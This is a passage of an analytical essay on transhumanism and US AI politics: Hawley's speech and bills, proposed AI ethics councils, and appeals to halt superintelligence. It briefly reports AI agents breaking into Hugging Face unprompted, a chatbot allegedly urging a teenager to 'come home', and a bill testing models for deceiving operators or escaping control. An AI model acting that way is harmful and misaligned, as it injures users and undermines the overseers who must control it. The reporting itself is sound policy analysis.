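She is right that the same people and ideas appear in both movements, and Hughes's strategy paper shows that at least one transhumanist saw political advantages in stressing safety. Transhumanist methods spread too. A presentation on the website of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, includes the reversal test. But none of this shows that the concern about safety was a tactic. The Transhumanist Declaration included a warning of this kind, and Bostrom was writing about human extinction by 2001, when doing so was not an obvious way to win over policymakers.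 Someone who thinks a technology will be extremely powerful has an ordinary reason to fear it.

Gleiberman herself also argues from stated aims. She quotes Bostrom's remark that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed" to correct readers who thought his warnings meant he opposed it. The quotation shows that he wanted people to build such machines eventually, but not that he wanted them soon.

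Bostrom's 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", which Gleiberman treats as central, is clearer about timing. He calculated that each second of delay in settling our region of the universe could mean that more than 10^29 people never live. He still argued that safety matters more than speed, because the future could last for billions of years. Even a long delay would lose only a small fraction of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that reasoning, a pause is well worth having if it makes machine intelligence even slightly safer, but transhumanists now disagree about whether it would.

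## Josh Hawley's speech against transhumanism and his AI bills

On 4 September 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave a speech against transhumanism at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He focused on AI, whereas Kass and Fukuyama had worried mostly about biotechnology. He thought AI developers were building the technology in pursuit of transhumanist hopes. Over the next thirteen months he sponsored several AI bills with Democrats, so we can compare the bills with the speech to see how much of his argument they include.

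### The argument of the speech

Hawley opened with the epic of Gilgamesh, which is about four thousand years old and in which the king of Uruk looks for a way to escape death. Gilgamesh finds a plant that restores youth, but a serpent eats it, and he goes home mortal but still human. Hawley drew the moral that people's dignity is "bound up with" their frailty and that a creature should not try to become a god. He thought the "tech barons of Silicon Valley" had not learned this.

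Hawley said that money could not fully explain the enthusiasm of AI's promoters. He said many of them "quietly believe" that AI will reinvent human existence, though only the less cautious admit it, and they look forward to a day when people live for ever in the cloud. He traced this belief to Julian Huxley's 1957 essay on transhumanism, in which Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took the "few" to be an elite that would direct evolution for everybody else, and concluded that transhumanists despise ordinary people and want to rule them.

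Hawley then argued that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man. In his view, transhumanism denies that worth because it aims to overcome the limits that ordinary people share, and AI threatens the common man's liberty because it takes his work and gives more power to companies that already have too much. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

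But Hawley's point about liberty concerns AI, not transhumanism. Someone could agree that AI companies are too powerful and see no conflict between America and people who want to live longer. Hawley connected the two points by claiming that AI "is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe". If so, it doesn't matter what the boosters believe, or what Huxley believed. The claim is also doubtful, because the effects Hawley described were mass unemployment and overly powerful companies, and transhumanists list neither among their goals.

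### What was old and what was new

Kass had also argued that people find meaning in the ordinary limits of human life, and Fukuyama had feared that an enhanced class would claim the right to rule. Hawley repeated Fukuyama's fear in a stronger form. In the version UnHerd (2025) quoted, he predicted "a new kind of caste system" in which genetically modified people would rule over the imperfect. He did not explain how AI would produce this system, and language models do not edit genes. Sam Altman's investment in the embryo-editing company Preventive would have linked an AI developer to the technology, but it became public after the speech, and it does not show that Altman wants a caste system.

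Most of the rest of the speech was new. Hawley said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers, and twice as many drivers for companies like Uber, out of work almost at once. He expected job losses in factories, banks and fast-food restaurants to follow. He complained that developers had trained their models on enough copyrighted work to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. He also cited an unnamed chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had made a very similar prediction that May, but as a warning.

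Hawley also differed from Kass in blaming a small group for taking power from everyone else. Kass had worried about the free choices of a whole society. Hawley's account is easier to campaign on, and it describes the collection of personal data fairly well. But it leaves out the many millions of people who choose to use chatbots because they find them helpful, which also makes the companies powerful.

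Hawley was less concerned than Fukuyama about people living longer. He said a billionaire who wanted to spend his fortune trying to live forever should do as he pleased.

### Huxley as a witness

Huxley died in 1975 and had no influence over any AI company, so his essay shows that the idea has a history but is very poor evidence of what such companies intend. To connect the idea with a laboratory's plans, Hawley needed to show that the people in charge of the laboratory share it, but he cited only "untold numbers of today's tech class" and named none of them. He also said that many keep the belief to themselves, which made his claim almost impossible to disprove, since a developer who denies being a transhumanist might be hiding it.

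Hawley misread Huxley too. In the 1957 essay, the "few" are the people who have so far come to understand evolution, and Huxley then says that the species can transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". Hawley quoted Huxley's statement that we must aim at the "quality of people, not mere quantity" as proof of snobbery, but it comes from a passage about overpopulation. The essay does not propose a ruling caste, although Huxley was a eugenicist, as Hawley said, and readers have good reason to be suspicious of him.

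Statements by living technologists would have been better evidence for Hawley's argument. Larry Page's reported remark about digital life, for example, is at least about machines, and Page had the money and position to act on it.

### The other speakers

Hawley was one of several people who attacked transhumanism or AI that week. Rachel Bovard, who helped organise the conference, said in the opening speech that there was "no such thing as a transhuman conservatism", according to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. She called transhumanism both boring and "an existential threat to human dignity", a combination that The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of 'Transhumanism' Paranoia* treated as comical. One of her jokes was closer to the campaigns of the 2000s than anything Hawley asked for. She told young men intrigued by "lab grown CRISPR babies" (CRISPR is a gene-editing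 tool) to throw away their phones and talk to more girls, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025).

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, went furthest, calling AI developers "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith". Tim Estes, who runs an AI company, attacked the large developers' business model rather than their philosophy. Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan, described a bright future that a small error could ruin. The same day, President Trump hosted a dinner for technology executives at the White House.

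### What Hawley asked for

| Subject | Demand |
|---|---|
| Work | Reserve most jobs for humans, including driving, entering into contracts and advising on critical medical treatment |
| Data | Create property rights in some kinds of data, make companies that use the data liable, and repeal Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post |
| Oversight | Make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine, have the government inspect all of the most advanced AI systems, and set safety standards, perhaps with age checks, for chatbots |
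| States | Do not let Congress stop states from regulating AI |

None of these proposals would ban AI or human enhancement. A rule that only humans may drive would destroy the self-driving car business, but companies could still build AI models as powerful as they liked. The proposals also wouldn't prevent a genetic caste. Hawley would have needed something like the existing rider on edited embryos to do that.

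Hawley's demands almost entirely address the new parts of the speech, and the case for them would be about as strong without the earlier passages on Gilgamesh and Huxley. The demand for inspection is a partial exception, because Hawley wanted the public to "better understand what the tech titans plan to build", and there is more reason to inspect a developer who hopes to replace humanity. But he had not shown that any particular developer hopes to do this.

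### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Twenty-five days after the speech, Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which takes up the demand for inspection. The bill would give the Department of Energy ninety days to set up a programme to test any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns during training). Nobody could release such a system without complying, and offenders would pay at least $1 million a day.

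The department would look for signs that a system could escape human control, deceive its operators, damage critical infrastructure or become a foreign enemy's weapon. It would also look for "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It would use the results to advise Congress on whether AI might reach superintelligence and how to prevent or manage this, "including potential nationalization". It would have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

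The Act would not pause anything by itself, because it would require developers to take the tests but not to pass them. A company that cooperated could release a model even if the model had deceived its testers. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill gives the department no new money and no power to regulate developers, yet called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That growth is not certain, but a department that held the test results and drafted the permanent rules would have a lot of influence over any later regulation.

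The bill's text justifies the programme by citing risks to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and healthy markets. It mentions "existential threats to humanity", but not transhumanism, mortality or human dignity. The release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), likewise stressed national security, civil liberties and protections for workers. Blumenthal could therefore sponsor the bill without holding any opinion about transhumanism.

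The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill attracted more attention after July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote that such attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before the November elections.

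Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 lapses with the present Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Blumenthal may be better placed than Hawley to revive a lapsed bill.

### Children, workers and hacking

Hawley's most successful bill so far is the GUARD Act, which he and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional intimacy, to anyone under 18. Companies would have to check users' ages and could face criminal penalties if their chatbots drew children into sexual conversations or encouraged them to harm themselves. Hawley cited specific cases to argue for the bill. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* described testimony from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after a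 chatbot had allegedly told him to "come home" to it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the Act by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that the senators first narrowed it by limiting the age checks to companion chatbots and dropping a provision that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors. They also raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence. Privacy was the main remaining objection, because a company can't keep children out without asking adults to prove their age. In June the bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote, and its House version had not yet reached the committee stage, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

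Hawley also introduced bills addressing his demands about work and data, though they were less bold than the speech suggested. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI but would not reserve any jobs for humans. Before the speech, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent.

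On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would extend the federal law against hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

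In *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a RedState columnist compared this to making a car manufacturer pay for a bank robbery because the robbers drove away in one of its cars. The comparison fits cases where a criminal directs the agent, but not incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody told the agents to break in.

Other legislators proposed stronger limits on AI development than Hawley, who had called transhumanism incompatible with America. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described the Frontier Act, whose main sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent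 ban on superintelligence.

Hawley's demand about the states remains unsettled. The Senate had struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill in July 2025, two months before he spoke. That December Trump issued an executive order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states with AI laws he opposed. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026) reported that six Democratic senators wanted to overturn the order. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws. Hawley would have to decide whether to accept that override in exchange for the power to block models.

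### The objection from the right

The American Conservative accused Hawley of choosing the wrong enemy. It called transhumanism a fringe notion and said the anti-ageing routines of men like the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson were bizarre but mostly harmless. It argued that Hawley needed a frightening opponent to sell conservatives policies that would really benefit labour unions. The magazine did not object to protecting children or personal data, but it argued that limits on automation would help China and keep American employers dependent on migrant labour. It said the political right should concentrate on immigration and left-wing cultural policies.

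Within two months of the speech, Hawley had introduced bills on dangerous systems and on chatbots for children, so the complaint that immortality distracted him from the harms AI was already causing is weak. The magazine had a stronger case for doubting that he needed to bring up transhumanism at all. The vote on the GUARD Act was unanimous because senators had heard from bereaved parents, and they did not need to agree on whether death gives life its meaning to support the bill.

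Brad Littlejohn defended Hawley in WORLD, a Christian magazine. He argued that a conservative can denounce an ideology, as Hawley did, or a business model, as Estes did, without denouncing the technology, which people can still steer. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that attacking transhumanism means crippling AI. But his argument does not show that the ideology explains the business model, since a company may offer companion chatbots to teenagers simply because they are profitable.

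Littlejohn works for American Compass, a conservative think tank that invited Hawley to speak at its 2026 gala. Hawley again discussed AI in moral and religious terms, asking Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and "the party of the covenant", as American Compass recorded. He sounded quite different when he argued for liability at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he called AI agents "a product", said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and wanted to discuss who should pay for the damage instead of "all of this talk about the end of the world". Even so, most of the other Republicans on the panel talked about keeping up with China, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

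## New ethics councils modelled on the Kass Council

While Hawley revived an argument from the 2000s, others want to revive the Kass Council itself to consider AI. M. Anthony Mills, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), proposed this in November 2023. AEI, a think tank best known for defending free markets, created a private council on the same model in February 2026, and in July two senators introduced a bill to create an official one.

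### Mills's proposal

Mills made his case in *A President's Council on Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis a few weeks after President Biden issued a long executive order on AI. He accepted that regulation has an important role, but he thought politicians in both parties turned to it by reflex. Regulators mostly ask whether a technology is safe and whether its effects are fair. Mills saw these as questions about means, and he wanted someone to ask about ends as well. For example, safety tests cannot settle AI researchers' disagreement over whether to build tools that help people with particular tasks or machines that could do everything people do and might one day replace them.

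Mills wanted a council that would advise the government but have no power to regulate. Like Kass's, it would include philosophers and social scientists, but he also wanted mathematicians, computer scientists and people who work with AI. Members would not have to agree with one another to give policymakers usable advice. Mills's example was the split vote in the Kass Council's 2002 cloning report. He thereby overstates how comfortable that council was with disagreement, since the majority compromised to reach its moratorium proposal.

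Mills also draws too sharp a contrast between regulation and questions about ends. A ban on reproductive cloning would apply even if cloning became safe, and the GUARD Act would keep companion chatbots away from children however well the chatbots worked. Legislators from both parties supported these measures without waiting for a council's advice. Mills's case is stronger on questions where people are undecided, such as whether it is bad for a lonely adult to fall in love with a chatbot.

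He expected critics, especially on the left, to call an AI council too weak, although the left had called Bush's council too powerful. He thought the two complaints together suggested that such a council was needed. That doesn't follow, because a council could have too much influence over embryo research, where the president controls much of the money, and too little over AI, where private companies make most of the decisions.

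### The council at the American Enterprise Institute

No president has created the council Mills wanted, so AEI convened one and put him in charge. At the launch on 23 February, Mills said the council did not aim to "forge artificial consensus" (Gervasini, 2026, *Council on AI ethics formed to balance innovation with human dignity*). He hoped to reach parents, teachers and business leaders as well as legislators.

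None of the nineteen members sat on the Kass Council, but at least two worked on its staff, Yuval Levin as executive director and Carter Snead as general counsel. Another member, the Duke law professor Nita Farahany, served on the commission that President Obama set up after he disbanded Bush's council. Ari Schulman edits *The New Atlantis*, which published both Mills's proposal and the new council's first document.

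Mills described the members as secular and religious, liberal and conservative. The religious side seems well represented, since at least seven of the members listed in the edition of *Off-Loading Ourselves* on AEI's site work at Catholic universities and colleges, four of them at Notre Dame. The members include an engineering professor and a specialist in evaluating medical AI, but nobody from a company that builds the most capable AI systems.

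#### "Offloading Ourselves"

The theologian Brian Boyd wrote most of the founding document, which appeared in summer 2026. He works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause. But *Offloading Ourselves* does not call for a pause. Boyd wants people to consider who they are and hope to become before they decide what to do about AI.

Boyd's method comes from Kass. Boyd describes uses of AI that make many people uneasy, such as a pastor who lets a chatbot write his sermon, and asks what the unease is about. He cites Kass's phrase "the wisdom of repugnance" but claims less for it than Kass did, conceding that gut feelings "may provoke more than they prove". This weaker claim avoids the usual objection that disgust has a poor record as a moral guide. It also means that unease alone could not justify a law, whereas Kass had wanted one.

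The method works well in the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana. He was preparing for a parole hearing when officials told him that a computer-generated risk score had made him ineligible. His good record in prison could not change the score. Boyd asks whether the wrong was the result, the loss of any chance to earn release, or the absence of a human judge. The answer matters because a more accurate algorithm might correct the result but would still leave Alexander without a hearing.

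Boyd also includes a case that counts against the unease, that of Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame who credits AI with letting her study mathematics, order food and find her way around independently. Boyd worries a little about a society where machines replace the kindness of friends, but admits it would seem churlish to refuse her the help.

Stories like these show what can go right or wrong, but not how often. Boyd gives few figures, but does cite a study in which the AI company Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot. Researchers found the potential for a user's judgement to become fundamentally compromised in about one in every few thousand conversations, and milder cases in about one in sixty. If those rates are typical, severe cases are rare but still affect many people, because chatbots are so widely used.

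#### Its opposition to transhumanism

One of the document's five starting assumptions is opposition to the "expressly transhuman or posthuman ideologies of Silicon Valley". Boyd's example is Sam Altman, who has written about a "merge" between people and machines and co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to bring it about. This is much better evidence than Hawley's quotations from Julian Huxley, because Altman now runs OpenAI and is paying people to work on the idea.

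But it is evidence of a transhumanist aim. Altman's 2017 essay on the merge presented it as a way for humans to avoid being left behind by their machines. Near the end of the document, Boyd makes the more serious charge that some leading builders and proponents of AI are "openly calling for the supersession of the human race". He doesn't name them, so a reader can't check whether they run AI laboratories or only write about AI. Mills had dismissed apocalyptic scenarios as "outlandish" in 2023, so the council he leads has become more willing to take such talk seriously.

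Most of the cases have little to do with opposition to transhumanism. A teacher who uses ChatGPT to write a lecture doesn't want to become posthuman, and neither does a widow who talks to a simulation of her husband. Boyd's worry about them is closer to Kass's worry about *Brave New World*, that people accept one convenience after another until they no longer notice what they have lost.

#### What the council does not recommend

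Boyd writes that the council does not presuppose how society as a whole should respond to AI. He comes closest to recommending a policy when he discusses children. He recounts the death of Megan Garcia's son, the case Hawley used to argue for the GUARD Act, and observes that a consensus is emerging against companion chatbots for children. He does not endorse that bill or any other.

Nancy Berlinger, who had commented on a draft, praised the document in her essay for The Hastings Center. She remembered the Kass Council for its work on cloning and stem cells, but thought the new document had more in common with *Being Human* (2004), the Council's anthology about human experience, and *Taking Care* (2005), its report on ageing. She also wrote that once a social technology is in wide use, "there is no going back". If she is right, a council that begins with chatbots can still help people use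 them well but is too late to ask whether they should exist.

A columnist went further than the council in Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*. He noted that Kass had influenced the attempt to ban human cloning and thought the council's arguments could likewise support a ban on superintelligence. Two left-wing members of Congress introduced such a ban in September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The columnist was also surprised that such doubts came from AEI and saw them as a sign of a growing split on the right between religious conservatives and people who want to build AI as fast as possible.

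He is right about one part of the document. Boyd calls the ethical problems of machines that surpass humans "genuinely unprecedented", and anyone who accepts his remarks about supersession has a reason to stop people building such machines. But the rest of the document supports limits on particular uses. A ban on superintelligence would not have given Calvin Alexander a hearing, and it would not stop chatbots from writing sermons, which today's models can already do. Kass also found it easier to move from repugnance to a ban because hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, whereas many of the people in Boyd's stories are pleased with their chatbots.

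### The Cruz–Warnock bill

On 23 July 2026 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat and Baptist pastor, introduced the *Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act* (2026). A commentator for Humanize (2026) called them an "ideologically odd pair". The bill would create a United States Commission on Human Dignity, with seventeen members and $2 million a year for five years. The commission would close on 1 October 2032. In a one-page summary for the Senate Commerce Committee, the sponsors compared it to "previous bioethics commissions" without naming Kass's.

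The commission would be responsible for defending human dignity, on the view that every person is unique, has a body and possesses "a rational and moral nature". It would also cultivate humility about "technological mastery over human nature", an aim that seems close to Kass's own views. Bush asked the Kass Council to inquire into the moral meaning of new biology, whereas the bill would give this commission part of the answer in advance. The wording does not exclude the posthumans to whom Bostrom wanted to extend dignity, but it gives the commission no reason to consider them. Ruth Macklin's old complaint also applies, since the bill describes who has dignity but not how to tell when a technology threatens it.

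Members would hold hearings and study AI, robotics, biotechnology and neurotechnology, and they would report every year. Federal agencies would have to give them information on request, but companies would not, which is a serious weakness in a body that studies AI. The bill Hawley introduced with Richard Blumenthal, by contrast, would make developers hand over code and training data.

#### Who would choose the members

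The president would appoint five members. Congressional leaders and the leaders of two committees would appoint the other twelve, divided equally between the parties. In States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026), Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, warned that the commission could still turn out "fairly partisan" because one party controlled the whole government.

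Jonker's worry is justified, but it does not depend on who controls Congress. If everyone appoints allies, the president's party always gets eleven seats and the other party six. Eleven members are enough for a quorum and could elect the chairman by themselves.

The bill would fix one fault of the Kass Council by protecting members from dismissal. Bush was able to dismiss Elizabeth Blackburn in 2004, but no one could remove a member of this commission without cause during a five-year term. The drawback is that the first members would serve for most of the commission's life. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, the president elected in 2028 would probably have few seats to fill.

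#### Responses and progress

The Center for Bioethics and Culture (2026), which had warned in 2004 that a posthuman world would soon follow cloning, welcomed the bill. So did Vardit Ravitsky, the president of The Hastings Center, but she told States Newsroom that AI developers should take part because the other members would need some understanding of the technology. The bill lets the appointing officials choose technologists but doesn't require it. Jonker pointed out that the focus on bioethics leaves out lost jobs, deepfakes and data centres, which are most people's first worries about AI.

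The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. It seems to have had no hearing or vote since. Like Hawley's bills, it will lapse in January unless it passes first. If it lapses, Warnock would be the more likely of its two sponsors to revive it.

Members of the next Congress have other priorities. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected Democrats to press for laws on data centres, the safety of the most advanced models and workers' welfare. Some also want new congressional committees on AI, though Lau and colleagues reported that several incoming House chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. The chairs would have less reason to fear an advisory commission.

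### How the designs compare

| | Kass Council | Mills's proposal | AEI council | Cruz–Warnock commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President chose members and could dismiss them | White House would establish it | Private think tank convened it | President appoints 5, congressional leaders and committees 12; removal only for cause |
| Powers | Advice only | Advice only | No official role | Advice only, but agencies must supply information |
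| Dissent | Members could explain their own positions | Same as the Kass Council | Welcome in principle; none printed in the founding document | Members may dissent in the yearly report |
| Output | Reports, some recommending laws | Advice that policymakers can act on | Essays and case studies for a wide public | Yearly report with policy options; evaluations of federal programmes on request |

Mills's version is closest to the original, so it would have the same problem with independence. The AEI council is independent of presidents, but none has asked for its advice. It also has the least need to settle on a policy, which makes it easier for its members to stay united. The Kass Council's hardest disagreements arose when members had to say what the law on research cloning should be.

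Mark Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds have proposed a different kind of commission, on AI's effects on work. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* describes a body that would include ten members of Congress and have thirteen months to produce "consensus legislative recommendations". Its conclusions would have a better chance of becoming law because the members of Congress on it could introduce the bills. This format suits a subject like retraining, where most members want to help workers but disagree about how. A commission on dignity that had to reach consensus would probably produce bland reports.

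### Whether a council replaces decisions

The obvious objection to an ethics council is that politicians can appoint one instead of making a decision. Cruz's record gives some grounds for suspicion, since a commission that can't make rules would suit a senator who wants few of them. In 2025 he championed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate struck from the budget bill. His AI plan that September combined a promise to "Defend Human Value and Dignity" with a bill for a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies could ask for relief from federal rules while they tested AI products (Roll Call, 2025). In a release for the Senate Commerce Committee, he presented the commission as a way to stay true to American values while leading the world in technology.

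However, the Kass Council did not replace political decisions on stem cells and cloning. Bush had announced his stem cell funding rule, and the House had voted to ban all human cloning, before the Council existed. The Senate was deadlocked both before the Council met and after it reported. In the autumn of 2026 the Senate was failing to act on AI, and there was no ethics council that could have caused the delay. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiators might not even introduce a bill before the election. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican had blocked a separate bill of Warner's.

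There is less evidence that the Kass Council improved public argument. Its cloning report seems to have changed few votes. The House passed Weldon's ban with 62 per cent of the vote before the Council existed and 61 per cent after it had reported. By then, most members had taken a public position. The Council had more effect when it looked for limits both sides could accept, as it did before Congress banned fetus farming, though that law changed little in practice.

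A council on AI might do better with questions that are still open. Few legislators have taken a position on whether a prisoner has a right to a human decision, and Boyd's discussion of the Alexander case would help them think about it. The model is much less suitable for urgent dangers. The Cruz–Warnock bill allows 180 days to appoint the council's members, so the first yearly report could arrive eighteen months after the bill became law. The bill doesn't stop Congress from acting sooner, but legislators who would rather not could say they were waiting for the report.

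An ethics committee can lead to a decision. In Britain, Parliament created the regulator that Mary Warnock's committee had recommended, but it took six years, longer than the Cruz–Warnock commission would exist.

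## The campaign to halt superintelligence and its use of replacement remarks

Between March 2023 and September 2026, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that employs Brian Boyd, organised or helped organise three of the five most prominent appeals to slow or stop AI. The other two came from employees of AI companies and from two members of Congress. Only one of the five texts mentions people who want machines to replace humanity. Campaigners raise the subject more often in books, interviews and press releases.

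### The 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence

The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

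The March 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it did not quote anyone who hoped for this. It quoted OpenAI, which had written that developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The signatories replied that the point had come. Quoting OpenAI made sense because the company could limit its own computing power, but the words "at some point" did not commit it to anything. No laboratory paused, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

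The signatories also pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies. In a footnote they listed human cloning, germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. These are rather loose precedents for a moratorium, because Congress never banned cloning and the American pause on gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017 covered only federal funding.

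The Future of Life Institute's next appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, is one sentence long. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

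The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Russell's description was more accurate, since the prohibition would end once there was both a scientific consensus and public support. But nobody has said how to measure either condition, and the prohibition could last forever if no one can show that both have been met.

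The Statement does not mention successionists either, but some signatories talked about replacement when they explained why they had signed. Prince Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it", and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, accused companies of racing towards AI "designed to replace people". Aguirre could have meant workers or the whole species. Companies openly try to automate work, but accusing them of wanting to be rid of humans is much more serious.

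The institute also published a poll, which its president, Max Tegmark, exaggerated when he said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that 5% supported the current unregulated development, but it does not follow that everyone else opposed a race. A better figure from the poll is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

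### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the exception among the five texts. In the preamble, the signatories oppose a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, carers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. They add that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". They do not name any member of this fringe or say what influence it has.

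The phrase also groups transhumanists with successionists, although the Declaration treats them very differently. None of its 33 principles restricts human enhancement, so a transhumanist who wants to alter humans could accept them all. In one principle, however, the signatories oppose legal personhood for AI systems and want developers to avoid designing systems that would deserve it. A successionist who hopes that machines with higher moral standing will succeed humans would have to reject that principle. Another principle repeats the Statement's demand on superintelligence, which does not depend on whether successionists exist.

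At the launch in March 2026, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, went further than the text, saying that Silicon Valley and the federal government were engaged in "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families" (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Josh Hawley had made a similar accusation against technologists six months earlier. Toscano extended it to the government, but the release gives no evidence for the charge.

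"Replace" is a useful word for such a broad coalition because each member can mean something different by it. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and evangelical leaders all supported the Declaration. In a supplementary statement, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked for collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies use AI, but did not mention the fate of humanity. Tegmark used the same language when he told reporters that the present path was a "race to replace", Dawn reported.

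The signatories include Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who had started a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He is at least one powerful developer who has publicly rejected replacing humanity, though he has not given up on superintelligence.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress across the industry, but did not ask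 anyone to slow down yet.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the letter's full text, which contains nothing about wanting humans gone. The signatories attributed the danger to competition, since no company or country wanted to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the laboratories' position in the same way. By one count that Mowshowitz quoted, nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included many of the most senior researchers at these companies.

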